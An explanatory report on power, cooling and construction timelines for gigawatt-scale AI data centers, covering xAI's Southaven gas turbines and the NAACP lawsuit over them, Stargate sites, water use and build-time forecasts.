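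In March 2025, xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis for Colossus 2. In May, after the protests over Colossus 1, the local chamber of commerce said there would be no turbines in Memphis. xAI then bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and ran power lines across the state line to the new campus. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, it rented many of the turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, whose orders from xAI totaled about 1,140 MW.

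The plant grew along with the computers.

| Date | Temporary turbines | Generating capacity | IT power at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 18 | 354–401 MW | 239 MW |
| December 2025 | 27 | At least 495 MW | 239 MW |
| May 2026 | 46 (state count) or 59 (satellite count) | About 1,300 MW | 490 MW in April |
| July 2026 | 69 | 1,775 MW | 946 MW |

The figures for 2025 come from the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), which quotes emails between the company's consultant and the state. The later figures come from Cleanview and Scientific American, and the IT power is Epoch AI's estimate. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the site needed about 1,320 MW in July. The turbines had about a third more capacity than this peak demand, which is close to the 30% reserve in the calculation above.

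The Mississippi Environmental Quality Permit Board unanimously approved a permanent power plant in March 2026. The permit covers 41 turbines (17 of 16.5 MW, 16 of 35 MW and eight of 50 MW), for a total of about 1,240 MW. At least 27 were under construction in July.

The permanent plant is too small for the current campus. With a 30% reserve, 1,240 MW of turbines can supply about 950 MW, enough for around 680 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 already had 1,246 MW in November. The company will need another power source before the last temporary turbines leave, and may need it soon, because Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that two more buildings were due to open by the end of the year.

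xAI has at least two options for powering Colossus 2. One is a set of five large turbines, totaling 1,900 MW, which Cleanview lists as on order from the Korean manufacturer Doosan. These would need their own air permits, and losing one would remove 380 MW at once. The other is the grid. In May 2025, the Memphis utility was studying supplies of between 260 MW and 1.1 GW for the site, but xAI had not made a final request.

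### Why air permits matter

The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, requires a company to get a permit before building a large stationary source of emissions. For plants like the one in Southaven, the strictest review applies at 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. This total is based on what the equipment could emit at full output, unless a permit sets a lower limit.

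In its lawsuit, the civil rights organization NAACP estimated that the first 27 turbines, which total 495 MW, could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. At that rate, 73 MW of turbines would be enough to reach the threshold.

Pollution controls can greatly reduce these emissions. In November 2025, the company's consultant told the state that the smaller turbines had selective catalytic reduction, which uses a catalyst to remove nitrogen oxides, while the larger TM2500 turbines used water injection. The NAACP's notice lists nitrogen oxide concentrations of about 2 parts per million with the catalyst and 25 for the TM2500s. The permanent plant could emit over 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants a year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*, which cites the company's application. That is about 1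 ton per megawatt for all these pollutants, compared with 3.4 tons per megawatt of nitrogen oxides alone from the first temporary turbines.

A developer can sometimes avoid the strictest review by keeping a plant's emissions low enough for a "minor" permit. In New Jersey, the developer of a 400 MW engine plant for a Microsoft data center has repeatedly failed to get a minor permit. Cleanview estimates that a major permit would take years.

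### Are the Southaven turbines mobile?

In July 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that the temporary turbines didn't need permits. The agency considered them mobile because each would stay on a trailer, and temporary because each would remain for less than 12 months. The company says it relied on that advice.

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, arguing that dozens of turbines running together are a stationary power plant. In May it asked a judge to order them shut down until xAI had permits and pollution controls. Each turbine weighs about 200,000 pounds (90 metric tons) and is over 100 feet (30 meters) long, according to the request described in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down Gas Plant* (2026). xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

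In June, the Justice Department asked to join the case on the company's side and have it dismissed. The department called the data center a matter of national security (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government take part but ruled that it could not end a citizens' lawsuit. An appeals court had refused to pause the case shortly before, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP.

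On October 30, Brown also rejected the company's own request to dismiss the case. She found that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that the state's advice did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The state agency said the ruling did not bind the agency because the agency was not a party to the case and the company could still appeal (Rozier, 2026, *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*).

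Neither October ruling ordered the turbines to stop. On July 30, the state had agreed to let 13 of them run until the end of 2026 because the permanent plant was late. The first turbines were about to reach their 12-month limit. The newest can stay until July 2027. The company says it will take about a year to remove the whole temporary fleet (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines*).

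In a separate challenge to the permanent permit, the NAACP argues that the state should have required offsets, which are cuts in pollution from other nearby sources, because the Memphis area already fails federal smog standards. The permit board upheld its decision after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

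**What the two sides want**

The company told the board that the permanent turbines would power American AI and bring jobs and economic growth to Mississippi (Mississippi Free Press, *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*, 2026). State and local officials have supported the project. Southaven's mayor predicted that it would bring more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in extra revenue for the city, county and schools. One alderman told Scientific American that the turbines lacked permits but were not illegal, because the state had exempted them for a year.

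Residents object mainly to the noise and pollution. More than 300 people came to a state hearing on the permanent plant, and every speaker opposed it. An acoustics firm found that low-frequency noise from the plant could be 4 to 16 times as loud as the usual background in a quiet suburb. The company has built a $7 million sound wall, but residents say it helps little.

The health evidence is less clear. One resident's monitors recorded fine particles above the federal daily standard about a third of the time over four months, but the monitors couldn't measure how much came from the turbines. Earthjustice estimates that the plant could now emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but actual emissions depend on how many turbines run and how well their controls work.

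### Stargate's engines and fuel cells

Two of OpenAI's Stargate sites will rely on smaller generators in much larger numbers. In Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage ordered more than 670 reciprocating engines of just under 4 MW each, with a combined capacity of 2.58 GW. The campus will have ten buildings and about 2 GW of facility power. According to Epoch AI, Vantage planned to hand over the first building in late 2026, before the chips are installed.

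About 520 engines could supply 2 GW, which leaves 150 as spares. If each engine is out 5% of the time, the campus would need only about 50 spares by the calculation above. The larger reserve may allow for hot weather and for running the engines below full output to follow the rapid swings in AI training's power demand. The extra engines would also help if many failed at once. Maintaining so many engines will be a large job, and Cleanview notes that developers have never proved such designs at more than a few dozen megawatts.

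Stargate New Mexico, also called Project Jupiter, will use 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom. Epoch AI projects that the facility will need 2.2 GW by the end of 2028, which leaves a reserve of about 11%. Each fuel cell unit is small, so the reserve may be enough to cover individual failures. The main uncertainty is whether thousands of units will work together, since one of Bloom's showcase projects, a Honda office park, is about 2,400 times smaller.

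Fuel cells make it easier to get an air permit, but they still need gas. At 55% efficiency, a 2.2 GW campus would use about 9 million cubic meters of gas a day. In March 2026, New Mexico's State Land Office blocked the route of a pipeline that would have supplied the site. Environmental groups also asked federal regulators to allow more time for public comment. Cleanview said in June that this could delay the project by years. The fuel cells could therefore arrive long before the site has gas to run them.

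### How many months must on-site power save?

Chase Lochmiller, the head of Crusoe, told Stanford students that his company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. That is $8.2–10.2 billion more than the $9–11 billion per gigawatt that Cleanview gives for a typical building with power and cooling but no chips.

Delay is expensive too. At Epoch AI's prices, servers and network equipment cost about $5.2 billion a year per gigawatt, so each month of idleness wastes about $433 million. The months saved that would repay the difference are:

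months = extra cost ÷ value of one month

| Value of a month's delay | Per GW | Months to repay $8.2–10.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of idle chips | $433 million | 19–24 |
| Typical revenue ($10–12 million per MW per year) | $833 million–1 billion | 8–12 |
| Anthropic's rent at Colossus 1 and 2 | About $2.2 billion | 4–5 |

The typical revenue figure is Cleanview's estimate, quoted in Scientific American. Anthropic's figure comes from its contract, which is worth $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs. If those are the roughly 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and another 105,000 at Colossus 2, they need about 566 MW of IT power. Few customers may be willing to pay that much, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

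If the owner has not yet bought the chips, a delay also postpones that expense, so revenue overstates the loss from the delay. Subtracting $5.2 billion a year for the chips from revenue of $10–12 billion leaves $4.8–6.8 billion, and the time to repay the difference becomes 14 to 26 months, before counting electricity and staff.

On the other hand, the gas plants probably explain only a small part of the cost difference. At an assumed $1.5 billion per gigawatt, the 37 turbines in the earlier calculation would cost about $1.9 billion. Avoiding four and a half months of idle chips would save that much. Much of the rest may come from building in a hurry and redoing work. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Cleanview said that Crusoe's approach of failing and trying again had "definitely not been cheap".

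Fuel efficiency matters less than how soon a plant can start running. With gas at an assumed $4 per million British thermal units (about 293 kilowatt-hours of heat), simple-cycle turbines supplying 1 GW would burn about $315 million of gas a year, compared with $210 million for a combined-cycle plant. The extra $105 million a year is about what a gigawatt of chips costs its owner in a week.

Even large fines might not change the decision. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the 69 turbines as one violation a day, fines could reach $8.6 million a day. At Cleanview's estimate of typical revenue, 946 MW of computers would earn $26–31 million a day. A shutdown order would threaten the company much more than the fines.

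If a grid connection takes seven years and turbines take two, on-site power saves five years and easily pays for itself, even at Crusoe's costs. If the grid wait is three years, as at Hyperion, the same turbines would save only one year. That would repay the cost of the turbines themselves, but probably not a cost difference of $8–10 billion. A late pipeline or permit can also cancel out the time saved. New Carlisle passed a gigawatt on grid power before Abilene did.

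## Does cooling limit the size of a site?

Cooling doesn't set a firm upper limit on the size of a campus. Nearly all the electricity a campus uses turns into heat, and an owner with enough land and money can install equipment to remove several gigawatts of heat. But the choice of equipment can make a difference of about a fifth in how many chips a given power supply can run. It also determines whether the campus needs as much water as a small city.

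### Why dense racks need liquid

To carry heat away, a stream of air or water has to warm up as it passes the chips. The flow it takes is:

flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity × temperature rise)

For a 130-kilowatt rack and a rise of 10°C, the two options compare as follows:

- Air: 130 ÷ (1.2 × 10) = 10.8 cubic meters per second.
- Water: 130 ÷ (4.2 × 10) = 3.1 liters per second.

The front of a rack measures about 1.3 square meters, so the air would have to blow through it at 30 km/h. Forecasts of 500 to 600 kilowatts per rack are increasingly common, according to *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026). At 600 kilowatts, the air would have to move at hurricane speed, whereas water flowing through a hose can carry the same heat.

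The liquid in the chips' cold plates usually circulates in a small closed loop and gives up its heat in a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes a coolant of three parts water to one part propylene glycol, which enters the newest servers at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C.

Most liquid-cooled racks still need some air cooling. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that air removes about 20% or more of the heat. At a site with 1 GW of computers, 20% would be 200 MW. Nvidia's Rubin servers are its first systems to cool every component with liquid.

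### Three ways to release a gigawatt

A cooling tower evaporates water into moving air. Each kilogram that evaporates absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so removing 1 GW by evaporation alone takes:

1,000 megajoules per second ÷ 2.4 = about 420 kg of water per second

That is about 36,000 cubic meters (9.5 million gallons) a day. A dry cooler, which is a large radiator with fans, uses no water but can't cool the liquid below the outside air temperature. A cooling tower can, because evaporation also cools the air. On a 40°C afternoon with 20% humidity, evaporation could in principle cool the water to about 22°C.

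A chiller works like a refrigerator. Its compressor lets it cool the liquid to any temperature the chips need, even on a hot day, but uses a lot of electricity. If a chiller moves four units of heat for each unit of electricity, removing 1 GW of heat takes 250 MW of electricity.

| Equipment | Water for 1 GW of heat | Electricity | Space outdoors | Hot days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative towers | Up to about 36,000 m³ a day evaporated | Low: fans and pumps | Small: about 33 large towers | Work well in dry heat, less well in humid heat |
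| Dry coolers | None | Low in cool weather | Large | Need warm coolant or help from chillers |
| Air-cooled chillers | None | High: compressors and fans | Large: about 600 units | Work, but use the most power |
| Dry coolers with water sprays | Little per year, much on the hottest days | Low | Large | Work well in dry heat |

The unit counts scale up Epoch AI's figures for the towers at Google's Omaha campus and the first chillers at Colossus 2.

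Removing a kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation takes 1.5 liters of water. Real sites can use less because some of the heat warms the air instead, especially in cold weather. Zhang and colleagues modeled evaporative cooling in 57 cities and found annual averages from 0.38 to 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing, with the highest use in hot, dry places. If a site also runs chillers, the cooling tower has to remove the heat from their compressors too.

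Han and colleagues collected company reports for 2024 from 12 operators, whose average water use ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 liters per kilowatt-hour. These averages cover whole fleets, including sites that evaporate almost nothing, so measurements at one site are more informative. In a two-year trial by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, adding a dry cooler to an evaporative system cut water use from 1.27 to 0.70 liters per kilowatt-hour without increasing energy use, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026).

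### The water main can take longer than the grid

A campus has to take in more water than it evaporates, because evaporation makes the water left in a cooling tower saltier and the operator must regularly replace some of it. Data centers evaporate about three quarters of the water they withdraw, so removing a gigawatt of heat would require about 48,000 cubic meters a day. Few public water systems have that much to spare. In the most recent national survey, from 2006, American systems serving more than 500,000 people averaged about 36,000 cubic meters a day of spare treatment capacity, and smaller systems had far less.

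Han and colleagues describe a large technology company's data center in Indiana that has been promised 8 million gallons (30,000 cubic meters) of water a day. The region's new water supply will take about six years to build, and the site may not be able to run at full capacity until 2031. Its servers use a closed loop, but the equipment outside evaporates water on the hottest days, so a site described as "closed loop" can still need a large water main.

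Annual totals hide this problem because a data center's water use on its peak day is often six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. Using water only in hot weather widens the gap. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the median site used 1.21 liters per kilowatt-hour if it sprayed water whenever the temperature was above 1°C, but only 0.026 liters if it sprayed only above 30°C. The higher threshold cuts annual use by 98%, but the pipes must still carry enough water for the hottest day.

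A tank can reduce a campus's peak draw from the water main. Suppose a campus evaporates 420 kg of water a second for eight hours a day and none for the other 16. If it fills a tank of about 8,000 cubic meters during those 16 hours, it can draw a steady 140 kg a second from the main, a third of the peak evaporation rate.

### Warmer coolant reduces the need for chillers

Heat flows from the coolant to the outside air only if the coolant is warmer. Raising the permitted coolant temperature therefore lets dry coolers work without chillers in hotter weather. Zhang and colleagues calculated how warm the coolant entering the racks must be for a site to run without chillers for 99.5% of the year. With evaporative cooling, 33°C was enough in every climate zone. Dry coolers needed 49°C to do so everywhere, though 45°C was enough across 77% of the world's land and 40°C across 71%.

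Nvidia's limit of 45°C therefore makes dry cooling practical in most places. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that the new systems needed no water chillers. Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026) disputed that data centers as a whole could do without them. Older servers and air-cooled equipment need lower temperatures, and even Nvidia expects some sites to run chillers for perhaps 1% of the year.

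Abu Dhabi, the home of Stargate UAE, was the only city in the study that needed temperatures above the general thresholds. It needed 34°C with evaporation and 50°C without. At Nvidia's limit, a campus there would still need chillers or water on its hottest days. The study used typical weather, so an unusual heat wave could require chillers elsewhere.

Warmer coolant makes chips run hotter, so they leak more current and draw more power. Using measurements from current GPUs, Zhang and colleagues found that an evaporative system used the least total energy with coolant at 21°C in San Francisco and 31°C in Hong Kong. PUE kept falling above those temperatures, partly because the servers' extra power counted as computing energy. Newer cold plates may reduce this extra power draw.

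The largest cloud companies tend to have a lower PUE partly because they specify both their servers and their buildings. According to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a company that does this can design them as one system, while a landlord with several tenants has to provide for a mix of equipment.

### The hottest hour decides how many chips fit

A grid connection or on-site power plant can supply only a fixed maximum of power, and dividing that maximum by the peak PUE gives the power left for computing in the hottest hours. With 1 GW of facility power, a peak PUE of 1.2 leaves 833 MW for computing and 1.4 leaves 714 MW. The 119 MW difference could run about 140,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's current number per megawatt. At typical annual revenue of $10–12 million per megawatt, it would bring in $1.2–1.4 billion a year.

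| Cooling assumption | Peak PUE | IT power from 1 GW | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, evaporative, central Europe | 1.10 | 909 MW | 1.08 million |
| Ideal dry system with chillers, Texas | 1.18 | 847 MW | 1.00 million |
| Epoch AI's default for the largest cloud companies | 1.20 | 833 MW | 0.99 million |
| Google, dry with chillers, central Europe | 1.35 | 741 MW | 0.88 million |
| Epoch AI's default for other operators | 1.40 | 714 MW | 0.85 million |

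The Google and Texas figures come from *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (Ren, Islam and Wierman, 2026). Based on Google's numbers, cooling by evaporating water allows 23% more computing on the same power connection.

That benefit is worth much more than the electricity saved. Google calculated that using 264 million gallons (1 million cubic meters) of water in central Europe saves 41,000 megawatt-hours, according to E&E News' *AI’s no-win choice*. At an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour, that electricity is worth only about $2 million.

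Over a whole year, dry cooling may use no more energy than evaporative cooling. Zhang and colleagues found that dry cooling had the lower annual PUE in about three quarters of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature they tested. Its fans can turn slowly in cool weather, while the evaporative systems in the model ran their spray pumps constantly. Uptime Institute's *Dry cooling energy performance can rival evaporative cooling* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from data on operating sites.

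Annual average PUE is a poor guide to how many chips to install. Ren and colleagues show simulations of two efficient dry-cooled sites, one in Texas and one in Virginia. The annual PUE was below 1.05, but the hourly figure often passed 1.15, and high values lasted 5 to 12 hours a day through several hot months. An owner who planned around 1.05 would install 952 MW of computers on a 1 GW connection. When the PUE reached 1.15, the site would need 1,095 MW.

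Batteries can move some of the peak demand to cooler hours. Suppose the PUE is 1.18 for eight hours a day and 1.05 for the other 16, an average of 1.093. A battery that evened out the site's power draw over the day would raise the usable IT power from 847 to 915 MW. It would need to store about 630 megawatt-hours and would cost about $190 million at $300 per kilowatt-hour. The extra computing could repay that within a year, even after paying for the chips. But Ren and colleagues caution that nights in places such as Texas may have too few cool hours to recharge a battery. They recommend using water first and batteries for the rest of the peak. The owner can also slow the chips on hot afternoons.

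### What builders have chosen

Colossus 2 uses air-cooled equipment. After the first 121 chillers, a large array of fans appeared beside the building between October 2025 and January 2026. Epoch AI identified them as air-cooled condensers, which release heat without evaporating water. Epoch AI estimates that by June the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power, close to the 946 MW derived from the number of chips.

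Cooling could fall slightly behind at the next stage. Epoch AI expects enough cooling equipment by February 2027 to support about 1,390 MW, compared with 1,531 MW of projected IT power. It assumes that mobile coolers will make up the difference. The company could rent these, much as it rented turbines.

At least six of the seven American Stargate sites will also use closed loops that don't evaporate water. Epoch AI attributes this to public concern about water and says the choice probably raises costs. The Shackelford County site's 1.4 GW of computers need about 2 GW in total, but would need only 1.68 GW at a peak PUE of 1.2. The other 320 MW is equivalent to the output of more than 80 of the site's gas engines, which would cost $480–800 million at the prices given earlier. This is an upper estimate of what avoiding evaporation costs, because some of that power covers electrical losses.

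Dry cooling can add little to total costs where power is available. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* cites a California case where switching to it saved 12,900 cubic meters of water a month and raised total costs by 0.7%.

### Would several gigawatts overheat the site?

Removing 1 GW of heat with air that warms by 10°C takes about 87,000 cubic meters of air per second. If the air passes through the radiators at 2.5 meters per second, they need an area of about 35,000 square meters. Even if the equipment took up three times that area, to leave room for access and airflow, it would cover only 3% of a campus the size of Stargate Abilene.

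A harder problem is that warm exhaust can drift back into the intakes, so the coolers have to work with air that is hotter than the outdoor air around the site. Arizona State University researchers measured air temperatures around Phoenix data centers and found that the air was up to 4°F (2.2°C) warmer downwind than upwind (Arizona State University, *Turning down the heat from data centers*, 2026). Average increases were 1.3–1.6°F (Particle.news, *Study Finds Data Centers Warm Nearby Neighborhoods by Up to 4°F*). The largest site studied had a capacity of 169 MW (Wiss, *Data Centers Raise Nearby Temperatures, ASU Study Finds*, 2026), so the effect at a gigawatt has to be calculated.

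Suppose a breeze of 3 meters per second crosses a square campus 1.9 km wide, about the size of the one in Abilene, and mixes 1 GW of heat evenly through the lowest 100 meters of air. The air at the downwind edge would be about 1.5°C warmer. A 5 GW campus with the same power per acre would be only 2.2 times as wide, so the wind would pick up more heat per meter of width, and the warming would reach about 3.4°C. On a still day it could be much greater. The owner could space the buildings farther apart, place coolers across the wind, allow warmer coolant or add chillers. These measures all use more land or power, but none of them stops the site from growing.

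The supply of cooling equipment doesn't firmly limit the size of a site either. Linesight's *Supply chain* puts delivery times for cooling equipment in the United States and Canada at about 26 to 40 weeks in early 2026, compared with 100 to 105 weeks for large generators. Prices for the main types of cooling equipment have risen 10–12% since early 2024. An owner who orders chillers and a large power transformer on the same day will probably receive the chillers more than a year earlier. Cooling is likely to delay a campus longer than power supply does only if the design needs water that the local system can't yet deliver.

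## How long does a gigawatt campus take to build?

Three campuses had passed 1 GW of facility power by November 2026. They took 16 to 29 months to reach that level, counting from the first land clearing. Builders can put up a data center's walls and roof in a few months, so the finish date usually depends on power equipment, the work inside the halls and chip deliveries.

### From bare land to working chips

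The owner first needs land, zoning approval and permits. Crews then clear and level the ground, pour foundations and put up the shell (the frame, walls and roof). Electricians and pipefitters equip the halls while other crews install chillers and generators outside. Technicians bring in and connect the racks. Engineers test each system alone and then all of them together, including during simulated power failures.

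The first building at Stargate Abilene shows how long these steps can take. The dates come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and two accounts by Cleanview.

| Step | Date | Months since land clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | End of May 2024 | 0 |
| Frame starts to rise | September 2024 | 3–4 |
| Shell complete | December 2024 | 6–7 |
| Chillers in place, first racks arrive | June 2025 | 13 |
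| Building fully running | Late September 2025 | 16 |

The shell took about three months and the work after it took nine. Some steps overlapped. Oracle began delivering racks in June, although the interior work was not due to finish until September. Crews began clearing ground for the site's gas plant the same month they finished the first shell.

Because steps can overlap, the finish date depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. In mid-2025, the average wait for a large power transformer was about 29 months. If Crusoe had ordered one with that wait on the day land clearing began at Abilene, it would have arrived more than a year after the first building was ready. Owners therefore order such equipment long before construction or look for a site that already has it. Abilene, for example, had a 200 MW substation that dated from 2022.

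At Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, power is the slowest step. Twelve tents in the north of the site looked finished at the end of August 2026, but none could run until a gas plant was ready. Epoch AI expected six of them to start in November. The other six may have to wait for a plant called Socrates the Younger until July 2028, almost two years after they looked finished.

At Abilene, by contrast, the gas plant was complete in January 2026, while the third and fourth buildings were not running until late May at the earliest.

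In the United States, getting power to a data center usually takes longer than building it. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, writes that a shell takes 18–24 months to build in most American markets, and cites the property consultancy JLL's figure of four years for the average wait for power. The gigawatt campuses got power sooner than that average because their owners found grid capacity or generated their own electricity.

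### Measured times to one gigawatt

Epoch AI measures build time from when land clearing or construction becomes visible until facility power reaches 1 GW. This excludes the time spent buying land and getting early permits, as well as any time the owner spends adding buildings after reaching 1 GW. The table applies this definition to Epoch AI's latest timelines, using its default peak PUE for each owner.

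| Site | Land clearing | Months to first operation | Months to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 | 16 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 16 | 25 |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | 16 | 29 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | 30 | Not reached |
| Meta Prometheus | April 2022 | 41 | 63 (projected) |

Colossus 2 had a head start because xAI bought an existing warehouse. Prometheus began as an ordinary data center campus, and Meta only redirected it to AI in early 2025, so its 63 months are a poor measure of how fast Meta can build.

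Estimates of build time depend heavily on the start date used. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) says construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and seven buildings were running seven months later. Epoch AI saw crews clearing land in February 2024 and dates the first operation to June 2025, 16 months later.

The end dates are uncertain too. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days (about five months) after its roof is complete. But it estimates that the two groups of buildings that opened at New Carlisle between December 2025 and March 2026 took six to seven and a half months to open after their last roofs were complete.

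Epoch AI (2025) concluded in November that gigawatt-scale data centers can take two years or less to build. So far, only Colossus 2 has taken less than two years. The shortest build time in the analysis, 12 months, was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

A campus with many buildings takes longer than a single building because crews and equipment move from one to the next:

total time = time for the first building + (number of buildings − 1) × interval between openings

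At Abilene, the first building took 16 months, and the other seven opened over the next 13 months, one every 1.9 months on average. At the same pace, a 2 GW campus with 14 such buildings would take about 40 months: 16 for the first building and about 1.9 for each of the other 13. An owner can shorten the schedule by working on more buildings at once, which requires more workers and earlier deliveries.

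### Stargate Abilene, building by building

Each of Abilene's eight buildings holds about 50,000 Nvidia GPUs and has 103 MW of IT power.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power (MW) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 | Crusoe announcement, satellite image |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 | State building filing, satellite images |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 | Satellite image, Oracle post |
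| September 2026 | 6 | 618 | Oracle's statement to investors |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 | Estimate from the pace of earlier buildings |

Construction of the third and fourth buildings began in March 2025, and building permits listed a finish date of March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that both were running by May 23, but Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, wrote that they were still not online in June.

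Oracle's chip deliveries suggest something in between. According to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. That puts the previous quarter's deliveries at about 69,000, enough to fill one building and a little over a third of another. Over the two quarters, Oracle delivered about 200,000 GPUs, enough to fill four buildings, which is the number it added between March and September.

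The 824 MW figure is less certain than the 618 MW figure. In September, Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI estimated early November for Building 8, reasoning that it looked in March 2026 about as Building 3 had looked the previous September, and that Building 3 had then needed seven more months. But Epoch AI now dates Building 3 to late May, which means it needed eight months. The same reasoning would put Building 8 in late November.

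The site was useful long before it was complete. Oracle said in September that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model there.

**The gas plant and the grid**

Abilene's 360 MW power plant took 13 months to build, from December 2024 to January 2026, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. Texas approved its air permit six days after Crusoe applied.

The plant can't have been the only power source for the first buildings. Each building needs 147 MW of facility power, so the old substation could supply all of Building 1 and about a third of Building 2. Five turbines were in place by the time Building 1 opened, and they could have supplied the rest.

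The substation and the gas plant together provide 560 MW, enough for 3.8 buildings. The second half of the campus therefore needed either more turbines or the new 1 GW substation, which looked complete in a satellite image from late July. Two more buildings were running by September 10. A shortage of power may not have been the only cause of the wait, since Building 6 still had no chillers in March.

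**Winter outages**

Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* describes an outage of several days, when winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling in "several buildings". Only two buildings were running at the time, so much of the site's computing may have stopped. The reports don't establish whether the gas turbines failed, and a site with only grid power could have had the same cooling problem.

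### The expansion that OpenAI gave up

OpenAI had planned to expand the campus from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW. Bloomberg reported on March 6, 2026, that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped the plan. Gardizy, a reporter at The Information, found that OpenAI had declined the extra capacity several weeks earlier. Oracle still planned to build it for another customer but later decided against it too.

Press reports gave several reasons, including failed financing talks and the winter outage. The Information called the power supply the "real reason", because electricity for the new buildings was about a year away. By then, Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's compute expansion, said the company had chosen to put the capacity at other sites. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", but its statement addressed the existing campus and did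 not mention the expansion lease.

Although the timing no longer suited OpenAI, the land and its future power supply were still valuable, and Crusoe soon found another customer. Crusoe (2026) announced on March 27 that it would build a 900 MW campus for Microsoft on the adjoining land, with its own power plant. The campus would have only two buildings, each using about three times as much power as one of OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) noted that Microsoft and OpenAI would be neighbors at one of the country's largest AI complexes.

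### New Carlisle got there first on grid power

Amazon's campus in Indiana reached 1 GW of facility power in March 2026, more than seven months before Abilene. Crews began clearing the land in Indiana almost four months sooner, which accounts for about half of that gap.

| Date | New Carlisle IT power (MW) | Abilene IT power (MW) | New Carlisle H100-equivalents | Abilene H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
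| June 2025 | 398 | 0 | 300,000 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 626 | 206 | 471,000 | 255,000 |
| March 2026 | 910 | 206 | 686,000 | 255,000 |
| September 2026 | 910 | 618 | 686,000 | 764,000 |
| November 2026 | 1,037 | 824 | 818,000 | 1,019,000 |

Cleanview wrote that New Carlisle had five times as much capacity as Abilene in March, but it seems to have compared New Carlisle's facility power with Abilene's IT power. The ratio of facility power is about 3.7 (1,092 MW to 294 MW). By September, Abilene had overtaken New Carlisle in compute while still below a gigawatt.

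The two cases show that building a power plant doesn't guarantee a campus will be finished sooner. If a utility can supply the campus on time, the owner avoids the cost of turbines and the risk of running them.

But the comparison can't show how long either site would have taken with the other's power supply. Abilene might have waited years for a full grid connection, and New Carlisle might have been just as fast with turbines. The sites also differ in other ways. Amazon had built data centers for years, makes its own chips and cools these buildings with outside air. Crusoe had never built a large data center and had to install liquid cooling and hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs. Abilene also used the grid from the start, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-site power.

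Colossus 2, running on gas turbines alone, took nine months less to build than New Carlisle. However, it had an empty warehouse and a former power plant close together, which few sites have.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. The third column below gives each site's estimated facility power in the month it was forecast to reach 1 GW.

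| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Facility power in that month (MW) | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 750 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 335 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 385 | Not reached, about 760 MW since June |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 440 | Not reached, projected for July 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 580 | November 2026 (estimate) |

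All five sites missed their forecast dates, and on those dates they had on average half the forecast power. Three reached the forecast power two to four months late, which is a fairly small error for buildings already well under construction.

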